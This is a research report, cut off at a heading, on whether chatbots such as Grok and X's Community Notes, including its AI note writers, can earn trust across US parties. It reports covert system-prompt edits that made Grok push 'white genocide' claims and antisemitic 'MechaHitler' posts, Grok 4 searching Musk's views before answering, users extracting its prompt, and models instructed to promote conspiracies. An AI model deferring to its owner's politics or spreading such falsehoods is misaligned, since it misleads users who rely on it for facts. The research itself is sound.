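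Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Across all the posts it answered, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Some of the questions were not sincere, since people also tag Grok to mock someone. When Wack and Warren excluded requests that looked rhetorical, the share of true verdicts rose slightly, to 53.2%.

Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look wrong, so they rarely publish a verdict of "true". Such verdicts made up 8% of the total in a database of 39 organizations that Wack and Warren analysed. This matters for cross-partisan trust because a party whose politicians are often fact-checked will mainly see its own side called false, whereas a bot that answers everyone's questions also confirms many true claims by the same politicians. Statistical agencies have a similar advantage because they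 publish each month's figure whether it is good or bad news for the government.

To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model that can search the web. When the model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% agreement between the bots in Renault and colleagues' study, probably because they leave out Grok's mixed answers. Even so, roughly one clear verdict in five or six might be different if the user had tagged Perplexity instead.

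Grok often gave users little evidence for judging which bot was right. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, told Al Jazeera that he trains people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere, but sees Grok users doing the opposite. Answers without sources discourage the kind of checking that Rodgers considers healthy.

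Still, for most of these posts Grok was the only checker available. X also displays corrections called Community Notes, but only when raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. X had displayed a note on 3.3% of these posts, and those notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI can change how Grok answers by retraining the model or, much more quickly, by editing its system prompt. Several edits became public in 2025 because Grok behaved oddly or users got it to reveal its instructions.

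In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Musk had been promoting the unfounded claim that South African leaders were encouraging a genocide of white people. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, promised stricter review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

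Dawn (2025), in a report from the news agency AFP, says the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, and Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. This was a guess, since a language model has no record of who edits its instructions. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, was more worried that Grok had been instructed to give "pre-authorised answers" on sensitive subjects.

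Musk has also complained publicly about particular answers. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of repeating the legacy media and said he was working on it. Whether Grok was right depends partly on which attacks one counts and how one classifies the attackers' motives. A fact-checker should therefore publish its definition and dataset, as a statistical agency would, rather than have its owner announce the correct result.

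In early July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic conspiracy theories and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts. xAI apologized and said that a code update had given the bot outdated instructions that made it echo users' extremist posts. The same week, the programmer Simon Willison found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had not instructed the model to do this. When a user asked for its opinion, the model apparently reasoned that xAI had built it, then searched for the views of the company or its owner. If this is right, a chatbot can defer to its owner without being told to, and a rule against political interference would not prevent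 it.

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering in language models, reproduces the system prompt of Grok 4. The prompt tells the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". This is sensible advice about opinion columns, but the model has to decide what counts as a subjective viewpoint. If it includes ordinary news reports, it will discount much of the evidence a fact-check needs.

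Publishing the prompts is a safeguard that lets critics argue about the actual wording. But it doesn't show what happened in training, and outsiders have to trust xAI that the published text is complete and current. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers testing Grok's advice on the midterm elections noticed that some requests contained extra instructions hidden from users. The researchers were using the developer interface, so the bot on X may not receive the same instructions.

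Musk's power over Grok resembles the Argentine commerce secretary's power over the price index, although the secretary had to dismiss a statistician to gain that power and Musk did not. Argentina's statistics institute published less as the interference grew, whereas xAI has published more.

### Measured shifts in Grok's positions

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared what Grok 3 said about abortion in February 2026 with what Grok 4.3 said that July. In one set of conversations, a simulated user who identified as strongly liberal asked for Grok's view and then pressed it twice. The average position in Grok's answers moved from 9.24 to 4.41 on the audit's scale, presumably away from the liberal end.

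In both months Grok usually avoided taking a position, so the averages come from only 34 and 44 answers. Grok 3 gave 28 of its 34 answers only after the user had pressed it twice, while Grok 4.3's were spread more evenly over the conversation. That difference doesn't explain the shift, because the averages after the second push were 9.18 for Grok 3 and 3.93 for Grok 4.3. A single AI judge scored all the answers. The audit can't show whether xAI made the change deliberately or it was a side effect of training a new model. Abortion is also mostly a dispute about values, so Grok's verdicts on facts may not have shifted along with its position on abortion.

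*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's version reads as if it had a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's voting record is, the more conservative the apparent author, but the effect is about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent money got no additional favour, so there is no sign that anyone adjusted the entries of candidates he was paying to support. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

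### When Grok contradicts its owner

Much of the evidence suggests Musk has had limited success in changing what Grok says about facts. Mantzarlis found that Grok still relies on sources that Musk disparages, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, who attributed this partly to Grok picking up references to news outlets from people on X, who constantly discuss the news. PsyPost describes a study in which Grok's judgments on climate change, Trump and creationism matched those of other leading models, despite its "anti-woke" branding.

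Grok also answers awkward questions about Musk. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public conversations with the bot, includes one in which a user asked why Musk was helping to silence Turkey's opposition. Grok replied that he wasn't directly supporting the government, but that X had complied with legal demands and blocked 126 accounts, including opposition voices.

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks commercial pressure explains this pattern. According to Hvylya, he argues that an unreliable political commentator can keep an audience, but an unreliable chatbot loses users, and AI companies want customers of every ideology. The argument is persuasive for questions where mistakes harm the user, such as how to fix a car or which medicines are safe together. It is weaker for political facts, because a person who gets a wrong but welcome answer about crime rates usually suffers no consequences and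 may like the product more. xAI may also have less reason to please everyone than Williams assumes, since Republicans already ask Grok for fact-checks more often than Democrats do.

Grok's verdicts on checkable claims mostly seem to follow the same evidence that other models and fact-checkers use, with alarming exceptions after some changes to its instructions. That makes Grok more trustworthy than Elon Musk's behaviour would suggest, but a Democrat still has little reason to rely on next month's version. When an answer annoys Musk, that is good evidence that he didn't dictate it. But when he replies that he is working on a fix, he gives Democrats reason to doubt Grok's later answers and Republicans who believe him reason to doubt the current one.

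## Experiments in which chatbots correct political beliefs

When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split by party. But in most experiments conducted outside X, people accepted corrections even from an AI they placed on the other political side, and the mismatch made them only slightly less likely to do so. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people trust the bot afterwards or would choose to ask it again.

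### Fact-checks from a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the most direct test, two experiments with 705 US adults. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot's system prompt told it to reflect its side's principles. The researchers didn't tell participants which way a bot leaned, but they listed some of its outlets, and its citations carried blue or red badges. Every answer had to start with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and had to cite at least three articles from the bot's own outlets and, where possible, a fact-checking site such as Snopes.

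Participants rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, from 1 to 5. Half the headlines were true, and half were good news for one party and half for the other. Participants then asked a bot about each headline at least once and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both bots, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 people picked one bot and used it for all eight.

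| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, both bots assigned | Change in trust, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts from the bots moved people's trust in the headlines by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the scale's range. Some of this may be compliance, because people gave their second rating just after reading the verdict, and nobody re-rated the headlines without using a bot. The experiments ended after the second rating, so they didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

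A political mismatch between the bot and the participant made no measurable difference when the headline was false. When it was true, trust rose very slightly more if the bot was on the participant's own side. In random pairs of rating changes, one from each group, the own-side change would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller.

A bot far from the participant's politics was less effective, especially when the headline was too, as when a conservative asks a liberal bot about a true story that helps Democrats. The regression by He and colleagues implies that, for a true headline four points away from the reader on a seven-point political scale, each extra point between reader and bot reduced the rise in trust by about 0.1. A bot four points away would therefore reduce the rise, which averaged 0.93, by about 0.4. However, participants rated the bots' politics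 after using them, so some may have judged a bot partisan because they disliked its verdict, in which case the distance would result from the rejection rather than cause it.

The experiments also tested bots that looked partisan but usually got the facts right, whereas a truly partisan bot might be less reliable. The left-leaning bot judged about 90% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one between 80% and 91%, depending on the experiment and the type of headline, partly because both had to consult fact-checkers.

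A chatbot that speaks for the other party may have an advantage in correcting people's beliefs about what that party's supporters think. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the party they opposed. Their estimates of what that party's supporters think became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The conversation also made them feel slightly warmer towards those supporters.

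### Effects by party, and after an election

Few of these experiments checked whether a correction lasts. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) did, during the 2024 presidential election. It tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it. Between October 24 and November 4, 5,432 registered voters either talked to a chatbot or, in about one case in nine, read an article. GPT-4o produced both. For half of the voters, it rebutted rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The others got neutral material on a related subject, such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, and rated their belief in the rumours from 0 to 10. About four-fifths answered again between November 11 and 15, after Donald Trump had won.

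| Voters | Belief in the rumours beforehand | Effect immediately | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Republicans | 7.1 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| All | 4.7 | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The immediate effect was almost identical in every party, which is encouraging for reaching both sides, but it left the initial gap of about 4.5 points between Republicans and Democrats nearly unchanged. After the election, the effect was still distinguishable from zero among all voters and among independents, but not among Democrats or Republicans separately. Those two groups were small, so the effect may well have persisted in both without being detected.

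The warnings also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points on a 0–10 scale, and by 0.25 among Republicans. This gain was no longer detectable after the election. Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence relative to everyone else's by about one point, roughly six times the effect of the warnings. Trust in federal agencies had also followed the party in power. A chatbot can change people's beliefs about dead voters, but their trust in the institution that counts the votes seems to depend far more on who won.

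Linegar and colleagues expected the chatbot to work better than the article, but the two had similar effects on belief in the rumours. The article group was too small to reveal a modest difference. Still, the facts probably accounted for most of the effect, and a well-written page might have done nearly as well as a conversation.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Studies also have to compare a chatbot's corrections with what people would have found without one. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched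 two of them, and the two they didn't research served as a comparison.

Research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The two tools had nearly the same effect, although the estimates are uncertain enough to allow a difference of up to about 0.2 points. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for users of the other tool. A further 1,711 people used GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, with instructions to flatter the user's views, or with instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side. The choice of instructions made no clear difference.

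Researching a topic also made people agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A conservative could take this as evidence that both tools are biased, and a progressive as evidence that the facts favour progressives. The experiment can't show which reading is right, and its main results aren't broken down by party. It measured beliefs only in the same session, and its chatbots mostly lacked web search. The comparison group's search engines may also have shown AI summaries.

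### Errors and slant persuade as well

In He and colleagues' experiments, wrong verdicts on true headlines affected trust about as much as correct ones. Calling a true headline false lowered trust by 0.96 points in the first experiment, while calling it true raised trust by 0.93. A bot that called half of all true headlines false would therefore not raise trust in them on average. In an earlier experiment cited by He and colleagues, ChatGPT without web search labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

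A company or government could also deliberately make a chatbot mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed leading models to either promote or debunk a conspiracy theory. The models raised average belief about as effectively as they lowered it. Debunking did produce more of the very large changes in belief, and it changed people's willingness to post about the theory roughly three times as much as promotion did. Still, these advantages give no reason to assume that people will resist a persuasive chatbot because it is wrong.

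An accurate answer can also influence politics. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote either with its default framing or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative perspective. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Scores ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

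People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who read the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 after the liberal summaries and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no clear effect within any single group, perhaps because each group was too small for a shift of a tenth of a point to show.

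These are opinions measured right after reading, and the comparison uses Wikipedia as the neutral point, which many conservatives would dispute. But the result matters for contested facts because a fact-checker looking for errors would have passed the default summaries. Conservatives who distrust an accurate chatbot because of what it emphasizes may be reasonable.

### Telling people that the AI is biased

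When President Trump called the jobs figures rigged, he was attacking their source rather than a particular calculation. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a similar attack on a chatbot in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 US adults each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants out of the belief without inventing evidence.

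Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of that group saw a stronger version that added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 towards President Biden's re-election, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

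Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, a drop 28% smaller than with no warning (margin of error 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% abandoned it with no warning and 22.1% after the stronger one. Republicans and Democrats did not differ clearly. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more.

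Calling a chatbot partisan weakens its corrections, but most of their effect remains. A politician's attack could weaken them more than the warning in this experiment did. The warning was a calm paragraph that people read once, while a party leader can repeat an accusation for years. Participants also had to talk to ChatGPT whatever they thought of it, but outside an experiment, someone who believes the accusation can avoid the chatbot and its corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite a study in which a hostile partisan setting halved the effect of information about the Affordable Care Act.

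Warnings that don't mention a party seem to be weaker. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that used a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics. Before reading the article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI reproduces human biases and invents evidence. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce how much they relied on the article. A correction of the article's content did reduce people's reliance on it, and the warning and correction together left people's views indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect.

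*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an AI tool that suggested slanted ways to complete people's sentences as they wrote about public issues. The 2,582 participants' attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people who correctly identified a chatbot's bias were not significantly less influenced by it.

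These results are compatible with DiGiuseppe and Robison's, in which the two partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than the message about bias in no particular direction did. A partisan warning gives people a reason to argue back, which they can do in a conversation. But someone who accepts a writing tool's suggestion for the end of a sentence may not notice that there is anything to argue with.

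### Believing a correction, trusting the source and coming back

Believing a correction, trusting its source afterwards and choosing to consult the source again are different outcomes of these experiments, though people often treat them as one. Trusting a source means expecting its next answer to be right, including on questions one can't check. A voter can believe a rival party's leaflet that says the polling station has moved and still distrust the party. Argentines also learned something from INDEC's inflation figures after they stopped taking them at face value.

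In these experiments, people's trust and beliefs did not always change together. A warning from Spearing and colleagues made people trust AI less, but they relied on its article about as much as before. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again by 0.20, yet people who saw it still changed their minds considerably. In the British study, research made people's beliefs more accurate, but their trust in institutions, experts, media and technology did not clearly change.

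People may also accept a correction without thinking better of its source, or think worse of the source because they reject the correction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had cut violent crime in Kentucky. In the larger of two experiments, run in 2023 with 1,072 US adults, an automated fact-checker described as either 67% or 97% accurate corrected the claim. Supporters of gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim, especially when the checker was described as 67% accurate. Participants' politics also predicted how reliable they judged the checker to be, again more strongly at 67%. The researchers didn't measure belief before the correction, so supporters of gun control may simply have started out more convinced. In the smaller experiment, which gave no accuracy figure,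 politics did not predict ratings of the checker's reliability.

People's politics affect which chatbot they choose more than how much they learn from it. In an experiment by He and colleagues where participants could pick a bot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Yet people in the first experiment had learned almost as much from the bot that leaned the other way. Cross-partisan trust requires people in both parties to rely on a source voluntarily. Suppose a chatbot's corrections convince half of the people in each party who see them, but 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are willing to use it. It would then correct 40% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, although an experiment that assigned everyone to use it would show no partisan difference.

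People may not return to the chatbot that corrects them best. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The conversations were not specifically about politics, but if people choose political chatbots the same way, a company whose chatbot corrects users' mistakes could lose some users to a company whose chatbot doesn't.

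## Community Notes: showing only what both sides rate helpful

X displays a user's correction through Community Notes only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Researchers call this bridging because it ranks content by agreement across viewpoints instead of by total votes. A chatbot company, by contrast, decides how its model answers before it knows whether both parties will believe the answers.

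### How X scores a note

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that people can contribute if they have been active on X for six months, have a verified phone number and have followed the site's rules. They rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, so the more active side could win by numbers alone. X switched to bridging on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

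Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula at the core of X's published code:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a baseline shared by all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n, so it raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign.

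X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. Its software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, choosing the values whose predictions come closest to the actual ratings. Contributors who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, which in practice run from left (negative) to right (positive). The software also penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily for leniency and helpfulness than for viewpoint. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high i_n only from approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

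Suppose that 90 left-leaning people (f_u = −0.7) and 10 right-leaning people (f_u = +0.7) rate two notes, and that all of them have a leniency of zero. For the baseline, take 0.17, the value that X's algorithm gives on the full data according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Everyone on the left likes Note A and nobody on the right does, so the best fit has to satisfy two equations:

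0.17 + i_n − 0.7 f_n = 1 (left)

0.17 + i_n + 0.7 f_n = 0 (right)

Adding them gives i_n = 0.33, and subtracting them gives f_n = −0.71. Note B has moderate support on both sides:

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all raters | General helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.33 | −0.71 |
| Note B | 70% | 60% | 69% | 0.48 | −0.07 |

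The old rule would have displayed Note A and held back Note B. Bridging does the reverse, because the 90 people on the left affect i_n only through their average rating, however many of them there are. (With 100 ratings, the penalties change these results by less than 0.01.)

The threshold alone can still let a fairly partisan note through. If the left gave a note 1.0 on average and the right gave it 0.2, its i_n would be 0.43. The live system would block this note because it also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and here it is −0.57. X also runs several variants of the model and applies further filters, so the formula is only the core of the rule. Outsiders can check the results by rerunning the algorithm, because X publishes both the code and the ratings, whereas nobody outside xAI can rerun Grok's answers this way. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the Community Notes algorithm, and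 99.7% of its results matched X's.

### Trust in notes and in plain labels

People in both parties trust these notes more than a bare warning label, though not equally. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried no warning, a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real note that X's raters had found helpful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note.

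Biden supporters rated the notes 0.68 and Trump supporters rated them 0.58. Compared with expert flags, notes raised trust in both groups, but more among Biden supporters, so the gap between the groups grew slightly. The gain was smallest (0.023) when Trump supporters saw a note on a post that favoured their own side.

The explanation in the note seems to have mattered more than who wrote it, since people trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert one. The expert flags gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer a crowd's explanation to an expert's. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's designers recalls a similar result. In early tests with posts about Covid, Trump and Nancy Pelosi, he says, people across the political spectrum liked specific, targeted fact-checks, even on posts by someone they supported.

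### Whose posts get notes

Community Notes displays notes more often on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. They found that raters flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025). Wolfson College, Oxford, reports that raters from different camps agreed on 10% of the notes proposed for Republicans' posts and 7% of those for Democrats' posts.

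These figures imply that contributors also proposed roughly 1.6 times as many notes on Republicans' posts. Bridging protects against biased raters, but it doesn't affect which posts people choose to write notes on. The researchers found about as many Democrats as Republicans among X's users, so a larger number of Republican users doesn't explain the gap. Republicans' posts may have been more widely read, though, and popular posts attract more notes. Still, the higher success rate of notes on Republicans' posts suggests that Republicans shared more misleading posts in this period. Replacing professional fact-checkers with a crowd, as Meta has done in the United States, probably won't make the two parties' totals equal.

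### How AI writers joined

X admitted the first AI note writer on September 2, 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI, describe the entry test in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Anyone can connect a model, but its notes reach human raters only after it passes a trial. Of its latest 50 trial notes, at least 95% must link to working web pages and 98% must pass an abuse filter. A separate classifier, trained on past ratings, judges whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 later published notes for rating.

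After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. None of these tests directly checks whether a note is true. Raters judge that when they decide which AI notes appear, as they do for human notes.

The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns X and sets the scoring rule. In June 2026, this writer drafted 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. It has to use the same public interface and obey the same quotas as outside writers, but human raters are now the main check on the company's influence.

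AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86%. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some may instead have given up because the AI usually proposes a note first.

### A three-month test on live posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence and was instructed to look for sources across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one if so. It wrote no note for about a third of the posts, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading. The system published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of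 posts, using 108,169 ratings. X labelled the AI's notes as AI-written.

These are the ratings that their statistical model predicts for a typical note and rater:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that the AI's notes did better across the political spectrum. The averages support this, but the advantage among raters on the right is close to zero. Another version of their model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes. By the definition of cross-partisan trust used here, the AI improved the level by raising ratings overall, but it worsened the gap between left and right, which grew from about 0.03 to 0.11.

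The choice of sources may be part of the reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and people in 1.6% of theirs, while people linked to posts on X far more often than the AI did. Raters as a whole were more likely to say that the AI's notes had good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, so the AI's advantage lay more in presentation than in perceived accuracy. They were also more likely to say that the AI's notes weren't needed, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

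X showed 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this gap, because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have appeared could have been due to chance.

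### Missing, late and vanishing notes

Only 10.9% of notes become visible, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Some of the rest have too few raters, and X's filters block others because their early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had displayed 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. The system is therefore weakest on contested facts, where a source that both sides trust would be most useful.

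Defenders can reply that showing no note is better than showing a partisan correction, and that the notes tend to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But leaving false posts without notes can do harm, because people who see warnings on some false posts tend to find unlabelled ones more believable.

Notes also arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while a post gets half its reposts in about the first six hours. Research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, and those attached after about 48 hours by less than 10%. AI writers will probably shorten the delay, though raters will still need time.

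Displayed notes can disappear when new ratings come in. Columbia Journalism Review describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note disappeared after about a day. Bridging should limit such campaigns when the recruits all share one viewpoint, but the recruits can still withhold the agreement that a note needs.

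### No notes for true posts

Contributors can also write a note saying that a post is accurate. Raters see it, but X never displays it beneath the post, even if both sides rate it helpful. Wack and Warren traced this to a setting in the scoring code that allows X to display only notes calling a post misleading. About a fifth of the 3.1 million notes written since 2021 say that the post is accurate.

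X stopped scoring notes that confirm a post is accurate for several months in 2022, saying that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. That year's ratings give little support for this. Raters gave that reason in 11% of their "not helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49% for notes that called a post misleading. X now scores confirming notes again and says it plans to make them eligible for display. Until it does, an accurate post about a jobs report that half the public doubts can't show a note confirming it.

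### Agreement and truth

Both camps can be wrong about the same thing, and one may reject a true note because it offends them. The scoring system may also encourage contributors to agree. Since September 2022, X has given them points when their ratings match a note's final status, and newcomers need enough points before they may write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 contributors who were active before and after this change. The correlation between their ratings and how closely a note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The smaller camp's share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes.

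Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity by the minority. Bertani and colleagues also found that the camps became less distinct in the months after X introduced bridging, but their explanation is more hopeful, that people began to look beyond their own side. Ratings alone don't show whether someone has become fairer or has learned which answer earns points. Neither study was a randomized experiment, and other things were changing on X at the same time. Bertani and colleagues asked ten outside judges to assess 160 notes. The judges rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

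### One viewpoint scale

X developed its formula in the United States, where a single scale describes political disagreement fairly well, as *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) notes. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings, using two viewpoint numbers per person instead of one. In a separate test, the second number improved predictions of unseen ratings by about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third number added almost nothing.

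They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. The second label is only an informed guess, since nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. Still, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

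Adding a second number to the formula would show why these notes fail, but they would still fail, because their general helpfulness came out low with or without it. If the interpretation is right, a note citing official statistics could satisfy both Republicans and Democrats who trust the agencies but fail because people in both parties who distrust the agencies reject it.

### Training a chatbot on the ratings

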